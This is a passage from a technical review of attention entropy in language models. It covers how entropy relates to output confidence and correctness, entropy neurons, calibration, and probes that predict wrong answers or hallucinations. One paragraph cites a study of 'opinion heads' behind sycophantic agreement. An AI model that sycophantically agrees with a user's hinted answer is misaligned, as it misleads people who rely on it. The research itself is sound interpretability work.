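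Li and colleagues also separated the quantities through training experiments. In the kind of reinforcement learning they studied, a program checks the final answer of each solution, and training makes all the tokens of successful solutions more likely. They restricted these updates to a fifth of the tokens in each response. They called the fifth with the lowest attention entropy anchors and the fifth with the highest explorers. The table shows the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base on four sets of maths problems after training.

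| Tokens that received updates | Average score |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 34.39 |
| A random fifth | 33.70 |
| Anchors (lowest attention entropy) | 31.72 |
| Explorers (highest attention entropy) | 22.10 |
| Highest output entropy | 34.35 |

The last two rows differ, which suggests that high attention entropy is not just another sign of high output entropy. Training on explorers failed in five of eight runs, with responses that shrank or degenerated, while training on the tokens with the highest output entropy nearly matched training on all tokens. The other three explorer runs averaged 35.80, so explorers are useful for training but hard to learn from on their own.

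Li and colleagues got their best results by keeping every token and shifting the emphasis from low to high attention entropy during training. This raised the average to 37.40 with entropy from layer 8 and 37.15 with layer 20. The reverse order reached 36.85 with layer 20, so order made little difference to the average, although it mattered on AIME, the hardest of the four sets (9.75 against 3.78). Li and colleagues tested output entropy only by discarding tokens, not by reweighting them, so the experiment does not show that attention entropy is the better guide for weighting.

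### Rising attention entropy in small models

Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models*, tracked both entropies over the course of an answer. They ran four models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and always selected the most probable next token. They compared the first 20% of each answer with the last 20%.

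Attention entropy rose in all four models, but output entropy fell in Llama and DeepSeek and rose in Gemma and Qwen. Adeseye and colleagues conclude that the spread of attention does not directly determine a prediction's confidence. They suggest that attention widens because later tokens must integrate more context.

A simpler explanation for the widening is that the attention entropies are not normalised, and the maximum possible entropy rises as the text gets longer. The last column of the table roughly corrects for this. It normalises each attention entropy for the position halfway through the relevant fifth of the answer, using the average prompt and answer lengths and assuming the entropies are in nats.

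| Model | Answer length (tokens) | Output entropy, early → late | Attention entropy, early → late | Normalised (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 360 | 0.865 → 0.477 | 1.453 → 2.119 | 0.33 → 0.36 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 133 | 0.508 → 0.996 | 2.053 → 2.621 | 0.59 → 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 26 | 0.528 → 0.002 | 1.766 → 2.050 | 0.60 → 0.56 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 431 | 0.245 → 0.500 | 1.533 → 2.248 | 0.37 → 0.37 |

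By this estimate, normalised attention entropy rose a little in Llama, hardly changed in Qwen and fell in Gemma and DeepSeek. In every model, raw entropy rose by about 40% as much as its maximum possible value, even though the answers ranged from 26 to 431 tokens. The shared upward trend is therefore probably an effect of length. The normalised figures do not match the changes in output entropy any better than the raw ones. In Llama, normalised attention entropy rose while output entropy fell, and the opposite happened in Gemma.

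Length may not explain every such increase. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that attention entropy grew by 0.023 to 0.031 bits per step in five open models, most of them much larger. The maximum possible entropy, $\log_2 t$, grows by about $1.44/t$ bits per step, which falls below the reported rates after roughly 50 to 60 steps. Beyond that point, attention entropy was growing faster than the maximum set by the text's length.

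Adeseye and colleagues also report a moderate association between attention entropy and output entropy. The averages for their four models have a correlation of about 0.55, but it falls to about −0.49 without Gemma, which has the highest average for both. Four models are too few to support a conclusion either way.

Research on human reading also suggests that the two measures carry different information. *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times* (2022) tested whether GPT-2's attention entropy helps predict how long people spend on each word after accounting for surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word. On the Natural Stories corpus, normalised attention entropy had an effect of 6.87 milliseconds per standard deviation, compared with 2.56 for surprisal. On the Dundee corpus, the effect of normalised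 attention entropy was not significant.

### Why the results differ

The summarisation result does not necessarily contradict the other two, because the studies measured different kinds of attention. Cross-attention in PEGASUS and BART covers only the source article, whose length stays fixed while the model writes the summary. Heads in Qwen3 and the small models spread one set of attention weights over both the prompt and everything the model has written so far. Attention sinks also affect the entropy of these heads, whereas Xu and colleagues removed many such tokens before computing entropy.

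The studies also combined heads differently. Xu and colleagues summed the weights over all heads and layers, and Li and colleagues averaged them within a single layer, so both results depend on how much the heads agree as well as how focused each one is. Adeseye and colleagues compared averages from the beginning and end of answers, which cannot show whether the two entropies move together from one token to the next.

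The relationship between attention entropy and output entropy also depends on the task. When a model copies from an article, the two are linked because finding the right place in the text also determines the next word. This happens less often in a mathematical solution. A predictable step may draw on several earlier results, while a word such as "Maybe" is one of many possible choices and needs little evidence. Xu and colleagues found that the relationship was strongest at the low output entropies typical of copying and mostly disappeared at higher ones, which supports this explanation.

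The task explanation is the most convincing, but the three studies cannot confirm it because they differ in all these respects at once. A direct test would run one model on both copying and reasoning, using the same heads and the same treatment of sinks, and compute the correlation over individual tokens. If the task explanation is right, the correlation should be positive for copied tokens and close to zero or negative for others, even within the same text.

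### Entropy neurons

Attention entropy could also miss changes in confidence that happen after the attention heads have run, since a model's output entropy appears to settle late. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) took the vectors from intermediate layers of several models and passed them directly to the final step that produces next-token probabilities. The resulting entropy stayed high through the early and middle layers and fell sharply in the last few. Some of that early entropy may be an artefact, because training fits the final step to vectors from the last layer only.

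Each layer's feed-forward network consists of neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Entropy neurons, whose mechanism is well understood, are last-layer neurons that change how spread out the next-token distribution is while barely changing which token is most likely. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out this mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*.

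The mechanism depends on the last two steps of the model. A normalisation step, usually LayerNorm, first rescales the final vector $x$ to a standard size. A matrix $W$ then turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 Small, whose vectors have 768 numbers, about a dozen directions have almost no effect on the scores, because $W$ maps them to nearly zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions. If $n$ is such a direction and $c$ is the amount that the neuron adds, then, leaving out LayerNorm's other adjustments, the scores are proportional to

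$$\frac{W(x+cn)}{\lVert x+cn\rVert}\approx\frac{Wx}{\lVert x+cn\rVert}$$

The neuron's contribution drops out of the numerator but increases the denominator, so every score shrinks by the same factor. Suppose $x$ has length 10 and the neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to it. The total length is then 20, and the scores halve. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, which keeps the tokens in the same order but lowers the top token's probability from 0.67 to 0.51 and raises the output entropy from 0.83 to 1.02 nats.

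No attention head takes the output of the last feed-forward network as input. For a given text, a researcher could therefore switch an entropy neuron in that network on or off, changing the output entropy without changing any attention weight or attention entropy.

Stolfo and colleagues confirmed the role of LayerNorm by holding neurons at their average activity, with and without LayerNorm's scaling factor frozen. In GPT-2 Small, freezing the factor removed a substantial part of the effect on the model's predictions for six entropy neurons, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. They also identified token frequency neurons, which change the output's entropy in a different way, by moving the output towards or away from the overall frequencies of words.

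The strongest entropy neuron examined in GPT-2 Small works as a hedge. It makes the model's predictions slightly worse when the top token is right, but reduces the error when the model assigns high probability to a wrong token.

Repeated text shows how attention and entropy neurons interact. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the same 100 tokens of ordinary text twice in a row. On the second pass, induction heads could find the earlier copy of each token and attend to the token that followed it. Output entropy fell steeply, while the hedging neuron became more active. When they capped the neuron's activity at its average from the first pass, output entropy fell by up to a further 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence when the next token was easiest to predict.

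When Stolfo and colleagues forced the three strongest induction heads to attend only to the first token, the neuron's activity dropped almost to its first-pass level. The forced heads had an attention entropy of zero and no longer detected the repetition. So attention patterns do influence output confidence through these neurons, but low attention entropy alone is not enough to tell what the influence is.

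Removing LayerNorm should disable entropy neurons, and Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, found that it does. They replaced every LayerNorm step in GPT-2 Medium with a fixed scaling factor and retrained the model briefly. Holding its three main entropy neurons at their average activity then had no effect on the quality of its predictions. The average output entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and expected calibration error rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, but its confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020.)

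The loss of entropy neurons probably explains only part of that overconfidence, since Baroni and colleagues think the increase is too large to come from these neurons alone. The share of attention heads that placed at least 30% of their attention on the first token also fell from 55.3% to 45.3%, so the experiment did not isolate the neurons' effect from that of earlier computation.

It is also unclear whether entropy neurons explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) selected ten entropy neurons in each model and found largely the same ones, with very similar weights, before and after post-training. It concludes that they cannot account for the difference. But it compared the neurons' weights, not their activity, and the same neuron can produce a different output entropy if the rest of the model makes it fire more or less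 strongly.

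## The argument from spread attention to a wrong answer

The idea that spread attention is a warning sign rests on three premises:

1. Spread attention shows that the model has not found the relevant token.
2. A model that has not found the relevant token is unsure.
3. An unsure model is more often wrong.

If all three premises hold, wrong answers should be more common when attention entropy is high. "Found" means a head gives most of its weight to a token the answer depends on, and "unsure" means output entropy is high. Each premise holds only in some cases.

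### Premise 1: spread attention means a failed search

Induction heads are the best case for this premise, because *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes them as searching the context for an earlier match to the current token. A head that finds a single match can put nearly all its attention weight on one position, but a head that finds none has no such position, so a wide spread would be a fair sign that the search failed.

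But many steps have no single relevant token. A head that helps to add up twenty prices may need to attend equally to all of them. Its entropy would then be 3.00 nats, the maximum for twenty tokens, even though the head was working correctly.

In *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, Ghader and Monz (2017) found that a German-to-English system spread its attention more for verbs than for nouns, yet predicted verbs better. They compared the system's attention with hand-made alignments between translated words and their source words. Nouns aligned with 1.1 source words on average and verbs with 1.2, so a system that only looked up the matching words would attend sharply for both. For nouns, 68% of the attention went to the aligned words, and entropy was among the lowest of any word class. For verbs, only 49% went to the aligned words, and much of the rest went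 to adverbs, auxiliaries, subjects and objects. The spread attention seems to have gathered the context that a verb's translation depends on.

The pattern a head responds to may also be absent. In a text without repetition, an induction head has no earlier match to attend to, and its weight may spread out or settle on the first token. If many of a model's heads are inactive in this way at a given token, the average entropy over all heads mostly reflects the inactive ones.

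### Premise 2: a failed search makes the model unsure

This premise is most convincing when the answer appears only in the prompt. Suppose a user pastes in an invoice and asks for its reference number. If no head retrieves the number, the model has little basis for giving one string of digits a higher probability than another. Training penalises confident wrong guesses, so a well-trained model should spread its probability over many digits.

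The premise fails when the model doesn't need to get the answer from the prompt. No token in "What is the capital of Australia?" contains the answer, but a model that learned it in training can give "Canberra" a high probability.

The argument can also fail when the model does need the token. Kumar and Sarawagi (2019) give a reason in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*. A calibrated model's output distribution has to reflect every source of uncertainty, but the later computation receives only the weighted sum of the vectors, which does not record how spread out the weights were. They conjectured that this makes translation systems overconfident when attention is spread. A network could learn to recover this information by recognising the blurred sums that spread attention tends to produce, but nothing in the architecture guarantees it.

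### Premise 3: an unsure model is more often wrong

This is the best supported of the three. In tests by Ostmeier and colleagues, output entropy predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.646 across five language models and five datasets. In *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) found that human raters preferred translations with lower output entropy in all six language pairs tested.

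The exceptions can be extreme. Fomicheva and colleagues describe two translations from Estonian with average log-probabilities of −0.50 and −0.48 per token, or probabilities of about 0.61 and 0.62. Professional translators gave the first 62 points out of 100 and the second 1. In the bad translation's average, high probabilities for function words offset low probabilities for content words. Unfamiliar text also barely affected the Estonian system's confidence: its average log-probability was −0.440 on sentences from its training domain and −0.445 on the Wikipedia sentences least like them.

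### Weak links in a chain

The premises describe tendencies, and tendencies don't always combine. Suppose spread attention has a correlation of 0.6 with failed searches, and failed searches have a correlation of 0.6 with being unsure. The correlation between spread attention and being unsure could then be anything from −0.28 to 1, because

$$r_{AC}\ \ge\ r_{AB}\,r_{BC}-\sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}=0.36-0.64$$

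So support for each premise separately is not enough, and someone has to test the conclusion directly.

Ostmeier and colleagues also predict that high entropy goes with wrong answers, but their reason doesn't assume a failed search. They hypothesize that further training would still change a diffuse attention pattern but barely affect a sharp one. An answer that depends on diffuse patterns would therefore rest on associations the model has learned less well.

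### Sharp attention on the wrong token

Even a sound version of the argument would apply only to spread attention. Inferring from low entropy that the answer is right requires the further premise that when a head concentrates its attention on one token, that token is the right one.

*Overthinking the Truth* (2023) gives a clear counterexample, using prompts that contain worked examples with false labels. A small number of heads in the later layers, which it calls false induction heads, attended to the false labels in similar examples and made the model more likely to repeat them. Experiments that removed these heads suggested that they cause a significant part of the effect. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) later identified two more groups of heads that help to process false examples.

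A misleading cue need not contain the wrong answer word for word. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined "opinion heads", which become active when a prompt hints at a particular answer. None of the ten strongest opinion heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct met both of the paper's criteria for an induction head, though seven of the model's 1,024 heads did. The same opinion heads also carried opinions that shared no tokens with the answer those opinions suggested.

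In translation, some of the worst errors come with very concentrated attention. A hallucination, in this field, is a translation whose content is detached from the source sentence. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, note that attention in such cases often piles up on a few irrelevant tokens, such as punctuation. For each of 3,415 German-to-English translations, they averaged the attention over all output tokens and over the heads of the last decoder layer. If $\pi_j$ is the average weight on source token $j$ and there are $n$ source tokens, the distance from uniform attention is

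$$\frac12\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Bigl|\pi_j-\frac1n\Bigr|$$

A large distance, which indicates concentrated attention, predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.80. The AUROC was 0.96 for translations fully detached from the source.

This result depends on averaging attention over the output tokens. In a good translation, the model may attend sharply to a different source word at every step, so the average is spread out. In a detached translation, it keeps attending to the same few tokens, so the average stays concentrated. Entropy at individual steps could be low in both cases and so fail to distinguish them.

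### Why translation was a favourable test

Researchers first tested the link between attention entropy and quality on translation, where premise 1 is most plausible. Most translated words have one or two counterparts in the source sentence, so there is usually a relevant token. The source sentence also contains most of the information needed for the translation, and its length stays fixed while the system generates the translation. The recurrent networks in the earliest studies had a single attention distribution per output word, so researchers did not have to choose between heads. They could also compare the attention with independent word alignments to check whether the system had attended to the right source words.

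Attention usually peaked on the right source word. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compared attention with the output of a standard alignment program. In five translation directions, the source word with the most attention was the aligned one for 72.5% to 78.0% of output words, but for German to English the figure was only 14.9%. In the example the paper shows, attention was consistently one word off, a shift that entropy would not reveal, yet the translations were good. Each source vector in these systems also carried information about the rest of the sentence, so a neighbouring word may have worked well enough.

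*Agreement-based Joint Training for Bidirectional Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015), which defined the attention entropy of a translated word, found that frequent words generally had higher entropy than rare ones. Frequent words are often easy to predict, so this pattern counts against the argument that spread attention signals a wrong answer.

### Rikters and Fishel's absentmindedness penalties

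Rikters and Fishel (2017), in *Confidence through Attention*, turned the argument into a score. Let $\alpha_{ji}$ be the attention that output token $i$ pays to input token $j$, with $I$ output and $J$ input tokens. Their score is the sum of three penalties:

$$\mathrm{CDP}=-\frac1J\sum_j\ln\Bigl(1+\bigl(1-\sum_i\alpha_{ji}\bigr)^2\Bigr)$$

$$\mathrm{AP}_{out}=\frac1I\sum_i\sum_j\alpha_{ji}\ln\alpha_{ji},\qquad \mathrm{AP}_{in}=\frac1I\sum_j\sum_i\hat\alpha_{ji}\ln\hat\alpha_{ji}$$

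The first, the coverage deviation penalty, measures how far each input token's total attention is from 1. A token with a total of 1 contributes 0 to the sum, a token with no attention contributes −0.69, and a token with a total of 3 contributes −1.61.

The other two are "absentmindedness" penalties. $\mathrm{AP}_{out}$ is the average attention entropy of the output tokens with its sign reversed, so spread attention lowers the score. $\mathrm{AP}_{in}$ applies the same idea to input tokens, and the hat means that the attention each input token receives has been rescaled to sum to 1. (The paper prints $\mathrm{AP}_{out}$ with an extra minus sign, which would reward spread attention, but its example scores are negative, so the version above must be what it used.)

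In one example, a translation system mistranslated a Latvian sentence about traffic accidents as an English one about the EU's "European Year of Intercultural Dialogue". $\mathrm{AP}_{out}$ was −2.81, which corresponds to about 17 effective source positions per output token. For a good translation, "he was a good man with a broad heart", $\mathrm{AP}_{out}$ was −1.08, or about 3 positions.

Bad translations with sharp attention were easy to find. Rikters, Fishel and Bojar (2017), in *Visualizing Neural Machine Translation Attention and Confidence*, built the scores into a viewing tool that converts them to percentages. The traffic accident sentence got 18% confidence. An English headline about the spin rates of stars got 95%, although the system had copied it into the "Latvian" output without translating a word, because copying produces sharp, one-to-one attention. The percentages aren't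 calibrated probabilities, since the researchers chose the conversion to spread the scores over the whole range.

To test the score on ordinary sentences, Rikters and Fishel asked native Latvian speakers to compare the output of two systems on 200 sentences in each direction. They counted how often the translation with the better score was also the one the speakers preferred. They then computed Kendall's tau, which is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, all divided by the total, so a tau of 0 means agreement at chance level.

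| Direction | Coverage | $\mathrm{AP}_{in}$ | $\mathrm{AP}_{out}$ | Whole score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Latvian | 0.099 | 0.074 | 0.123 | 0.086 |
| Latvian to English | −0.012 | −0.153 | −0.200 | −0.153 |

A tau of 0.123 means that attention entropy matched the judges' choice in 56% of the pairs, and −0.200 means 40%. Even if all 200 pairs counted, the standard error would be about 0.07, so the positive result could easily be chance, while the negative one is less likely to be. Rikters and Fishel suggest that good translations get low scores when they don't follow the source word by word.

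### Filtering training data by attention

The attention score worked better as a filter for training data. Translation systems improve when they also train on synthetic sentence pairs, which researchers make by running ordinary text through an existing system. Rikters and Fishel compared training with all of these pairs, with the half that had the best attention scores, and with the half to which a separate language model assigned the highest probability. They measured translation quality in BLEU, a 0-to-100 score based on the word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. The table gives the scores on the test set.

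| Synthetic training data | English to Latvian | Latvian to English | English to German | German to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.90 | 12.40 | 20.11 | 26.26 |
| All | 13.50 | 13.81 | 22.68 | 29.35 |
| Best half by language model | 13.52 | 14.30 | 23.48 | 29.42 |
| Best half by attention | 12.76 | 14.83 | 23.16 | 29.47 |

The paper's headline gain of 2.22 BLEU is for Latvian to English on a development set of only 200 sentences, where the score rose from 9.01 to 11.23. On the test set, the gain was 1.02. Filtering by attention raised scores slightly in both German directions and lowered the English to Latvian score by 0.74. Averaged across the four directions, it gained 0.22 BLEU over using all the data, compared with 0.35 for the language-model filter.

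Rikters and Fishel also used the score to choose between two systems' translations of each sentence. This gained 0.99 BLEU over the better system for English to Latvian, where the two were about equally good. It lost 3.47 BLEU for German to English, where one system was much better. They note that a badly trained system can be more confident in a bad translation than a good system is in a decent one. Attention entropy is therefore not directly comparable between models.

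### Calibration at low and high attention entropy

Kumar and Sarawagi asked whether a system's probabilities are less trustworthy when its attention is spread. They split the predictions of five recurrent translation systems into two groups at an attention entropy of 1.0. For each group, they computed a version of expected calibration error (ECE) that covers the whole next-token distribution.

| System | ECE, low attention entropy (%) | ECE, high attention entropy (%) |
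|---|---|---|
| English to Vietnamese, NMT | 9.0 | 13.0 |
| English to German, GNMT, 4 layers | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| English to German, GNMT, 8 layers | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| German to English, NMT | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| German to English, GNMT | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| The same system, probabilities of 0.8 to 1.0 only | 3.9 | 5.9 |

Calibration was worse at high entropy in four of the five systems. The German-to-English GNMT system showed the opposite pattern, but it matched the others when Kumar and Sarawagi looked only at its confident predictions. They report that restricted comparison for this system alone, so it is a weaker check than the same analysis of all five would be.

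ECE measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, not the error rate, and all five systems were overconfident overall. In the highest confidence range, the Vietnamese system gave its predictions an average probability of 0.98 and got 82% of them right. The higher ECE at high entropy is therefore probably extra overconfidence. This counts against premise 2, because spread attention did not make these systems as unsure as they should have been. So attention entropy might also reveal errors that the output probabilities don't show.

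Kumar and Sarawagi tried to exploit this by correcting each token's probability according to its original value, the attention entropy and how much of the source the system had already covered. This reduced the Vietnamese system's ECE from 9.8% to 3.5%. A standard correction that ignores attention and rescales all predictions by one constant reduced it to 3.8%, and the two methods also differed by at most 0.3 points in the other four recurrent systems, so attention entropy added little to calibration. Kumar and Sarawagi's correction preserved translation quality better, with gains of up to 0.4 BLEU over the uncorrected systems, but this experiment can't separate the effect of attention entropy from that of coverage.

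### Attention entropy in transformer translation

Kumar and Sarawagi left their one transformer out of the entropy comparison because it was unclear how to measure attention uncertainty with many heads. Fomicheva and colleagues tried several ways to measure it. They computed the entropy of the attention to the source sentence for every head in every decoder layer, averaged it over output tokens, and compared it with professional translators' ratings of 1,000 Wikipedia sentences per language pair. In the table, a positive correlation means that lower entropy went with better translations.

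| Language pair | Output entropy | Attention entropy, average of heads | Attention entropy, best head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala to English | 0.457 | 0.10 | 0.255 |
| Nepali to English | 0.528 | 0.205 | 0.381 |
| Estonian to English | 0.421 | 0.377 | 0.416 |
| Romanian to English | 0.613 | 0.382 | 0.636 |
| English to German | 0.147 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| English to Chinese | 0.251 | 0.112 | 0.168 |

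In every row, the correlation has the sign that the argument predicts, which is better evidence than the small Latvian study gave. But attention entropy averaged over heads always predicted the ratings less well than output entropy did, and at its best, for Romanian, it explained about 15% of their variance. Fomicheva and colleagues explain this partly by noting that words in different languages don't map one-to-one, so high attention entropy need not mean a poor translation.

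The best single head did much better than the average and beat output entropy for Romanian and German. However, finding that head requires human ratings, and the best of several dozen heads will score well partly by chance unless researchers choose it on one set of sentences and test it on another. The gap between the best head and the average still fits premise 1, since only some heads serve to find the matching word and averaging mixes them with heads that do other things.

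### The opposite guess

In *Attention, please!*, an early version of their survey, Galassi, Lippi and Torroni (2019) give the usual argument that nearly uniform attention may mean the model could not identify the useful parts of the input, which may lead to errors. But a few sentences later they speculate that high entropy, or the presence of weights above some threshold, may go with a higher probability of success. The published version repeats this speculation, and neither version offers data for it.

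It may be a slip, because the two proposed signs conflict. If one of 20 tokens has a weight of 0.9, the entropy can be at most 0.62 nats, far below the maximum of 3.00. But the guess has some support. Ghader and Monz found spread attention alongside good predictions for verbs, and the Latvian-to-English judges tended to prefer the translations with higher attention entropy. In recent language models, however, Ostmeier and colleagues found higher entropy in wrong answers.

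## Predicting correct answers from the entropy of individual heads

A probe trained on graded answers can learn whether spread attention in each head is a good or a bad sign, so researchers don't have to decide this in advance. Two studies from 2026 built such probes for open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Ostmeier and colleagues sampled 30,000 training questions per dataset, while van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, used 2,000 or fewer. The probes in both studies predicted correctness well above chance. It is less clear that they measure confidence, because wrong answers are often longer and length also changes attention entropy.

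### From attention weights to a probability

Take Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, and a trivia question. The model writes its answer, always choosing the most probable token, and the researcher saves the attention weights at each answer token. For each head $k$, a measure of spread $f$ is averaged over the $n$ tokens of the answer:

$$x_k=\frac1n\sum_{t}f\bigl(a^{(k)}_t\bigr)$$

Each answer, whatever its length, is now represented by a list of 1,024 numbers. Ostmeier and colleagues use $f=1-\sum_j a_j^2$, a function of order-2 Rényi entropy that increases as attention spreads out. Van Dijk uses the divergence from uniform, $\ln t-H_t$, which is higher when attention is more concentrated.

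Next, a program compares the answer with a reference and records a label $z$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. After many questions, logistic regression learns to turn the list of numbers into a probability of being right:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_k\beta_k x_k)}}$$

Training chooses the constant $b$ and one coefficient $\beta_k$ per head so as to minimise

$$-\sum_i\bigl[z_i\ln p_i+(1-z_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr]+\lambda\sum_k|\beta_k|$$

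The first part is large when the probe gave a low probability to what happened. The second part, known as the lasso or L1 penalty, penalizes every nonzero coefficient. It pushes the coefficients of unhelpful heads to exactly zero, so the probe uses only a small subset of the heads.

The coefficients can have either sign, so sharper attention can raise the predicted probability that an answer is correct in one head and lower it in another. Suppose a probe uses two heads, with $b=4$ and coefficients of −5 and 2, and that an answer has spreads of 0.8 and 0.5 on the first measure. The sum is 1, which gives a probability of 0.73. If only the first head's spread falls, to 0.4, the probability rises to 0.95. If only the second head's spread falls, to 0.1, the probability drops to 0.55.

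### Scores on familiar datasets

Ostmeier and colleagues trained separate probes on three datasets and tested each probe on unseen questions from the dataset it was trained on. TriviaQA has trivia questions without supporting text, HotpotQA has questions with passages, and MedMCQA has multiple-choice medical questions. The table gives the AUROC of each probe.

| Model | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MedMCQA |
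|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.894 | 0.874 | 0.891 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.892 | 0.848 | 0.911 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.877 | – | 0.860 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.879 | 0.858 | 0.739 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.908 | 0.828 | 0.879 |

The probe trained on head entropies averaged 0.867. The same kind of probe averaged 0.818 with the features of Lookback Lens, which compares attention to the prompt with attention to the generated text, and 0.868 with the model's final-layer vectors. So on familiar questions, the spread of attention predicts correctness about as well as the final-layer vectors do, even though it leaves out which tokens the heads attended to and what they copied.

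Larger Qwen3 models did not give better probes. More flexible classifiers seldom helped either, and a small neural network did much worse than logistic regression for Gemma on HotpotQA (0.650 against 0.828). Small differences between scores are weak evidence, because the paper gives Llama's result on TriviaQA as 0.879 in the main experiment but about 0.94 in some secondary ones, and doesn't explain the gap.

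Van Dijk tested three models on TriviaQA, HotpotQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Each cell shows the AUROC, with the expected calibration error (ECE) in brackets.

| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.906 (0.201) | 0.906 (0.224) | 0.891 (0.219) |
| TriviaQA | 0.835 (0.059) | 0.846 (0.064) | 0.835 (0.059) |
| HotpotQA | 0.804 (0.064) | 0.796 (0.086) | 0.778 (0.096) |
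| GSM8K | 0.767 (0.060) | 0.945 (0.050) | 0.789 (0.044) |

The TruthfulQA scores look the most impressive but are based on the least data. Van Dijk used 272 questions per random seed, so each probe was trained on about 218 answers and tested on about 54. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads, roughly three for every training answer. An AUROC of 0.9 from 54 answers has a standard error of about 0.04, although averaging over several splits reduces this error somewhat. The probes were also poorly calibrated on this dataset, with an ECE of at least 0.2.

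The TriviaQA row may also contain an error. Its results for Llama and Mistral are identical in AUROC, accuracy, ECE and all three standard deviations, which is very unlikely for two different models.

Outside TruthfulQA, the ECE ranged from 0.04 to 0.10, so the probabilities were reasonably close to the observed frequencies. Van Dijk always drew the training and test questions from the same dataset, so we don't know whether answers given an 80% probability would still be correct about 80% of the time on a different dataset.

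Van Dijk's comparison with other methods is weaker evidence than the probe results themselves. For Mistral-7B on HotpotQA, the probe's AUROC is 0.78, compared with 0.71 for another attention-based method and 0.70 for two methods that sample several answers. But van Dijk took the other methods' scores from a 2025 paper by Bazarova and colleagues instead of running those methods on the same answers. Differences in prompts, sampled questions or grading could account for part of a gap of 0.07. The sampling methods also use no graded answers, which makes their task harder than that of a probe trained on graded answers from the same dataset.

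### New datasets and the untrained average

Ostmeier and colleagues also tested their probes on datasets outside the training domain, including FEVER, which asks whether evidence supports a claim, and MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The entropy probe transferred best. Its average AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.74, compared with a fall from 0.82 to 0.65 for Lookback Lens and from 0.87 to 0.62 for the final-layer vectors.

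However, the researchers could have skipped the training. When they averaged the spread over all heads and assumed that more spread means a higher chance of error, the AUROC was 0.736. The transferred probe gained 0.001 over this average in paired comparisons. Whatever the probe had learned about individual heads on one dataset was of no measurable use on the next. (The abstract says that the untrained average matches a transferred probe on hidden states, the model's internal vectors, but the detailed results put that probe at 0.62. The matching figure belongs to the entropy probe.)

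The untrained average still did better than other scores that need no training. The closest, an attention score from the hallucination detector LLM-Check, reached 0.685, and the model's stated confidence reached 0.655. By dataset, the untrained average scored 0.879 on MATH, 0.806 on MedMCQA, 0.693 on TriviaQA, 0.668 on HotpotQA and 0.632 on FEVER. It varied as much between models as between datasets.

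| Model | Output entropy | Attention spread, averaged over heads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.580 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.628 | 0.821 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.576 | 0.800 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.706 | 0.733 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.723 | 0.536 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, attention entropy averaged over heads predicts correct answers barely better than guessing, while output entropy works well. In the Qwen3 models, the opposite is true. Ostmeier and colleagues point out that Llama is the only model here that does not write out its reasoning before answering, but they leave the cause of the difference as an open question.

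A trained probe is therefore useful mainly when someone can collect graded answers to the same kind of question. In that case, the probe beat the untrained average by 0.141. Its performance levelled off at about a fifth of the training data. That is 6,000 answers if the full set was the 30,000 described in the main experiment, or 10,000 if it was the 50,000 given for the data-size experiment.

### Prediction from the question alone

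Part of the signal exists before the model has written anything. For Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, van Dijk trained the probe on attention divergence averaged over the prompt alone (AUROC 0.767), the answer alone (0.871) or both together (0.822). The prompt-only probe's margin over chance (0.267) was nearly three quarters of the answer-only probe's (0.371).

Such a probe could be useful, for example, for sending a difficult question to a larger model without first generating an answer. But it can't measure confidence in a particular answer. If the model samples "Canberra" once and "Sydney" once for the same question, a probe that uses only the prompt gives both the same score.

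Van Dijk suggests that the result reflects ambiguous prompts or missing context. Alternatively, the probe may be detecting the question's topic. A model may answer questions about capital cities more accurately than questions about minor cricketers, and a probe trained on graded answers could learn this difference from heads that respond to names and topics. Prompt length alone predicts little, with an AUROC of 0.44, or 0.56 with the sign reversed.

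The combined result also shows that averaging over more text can make predictions worse. The prompt tokens carry a weaker signal than the answer tokens, so including them dilutes the signal from the answer.

### Removing heads and layers

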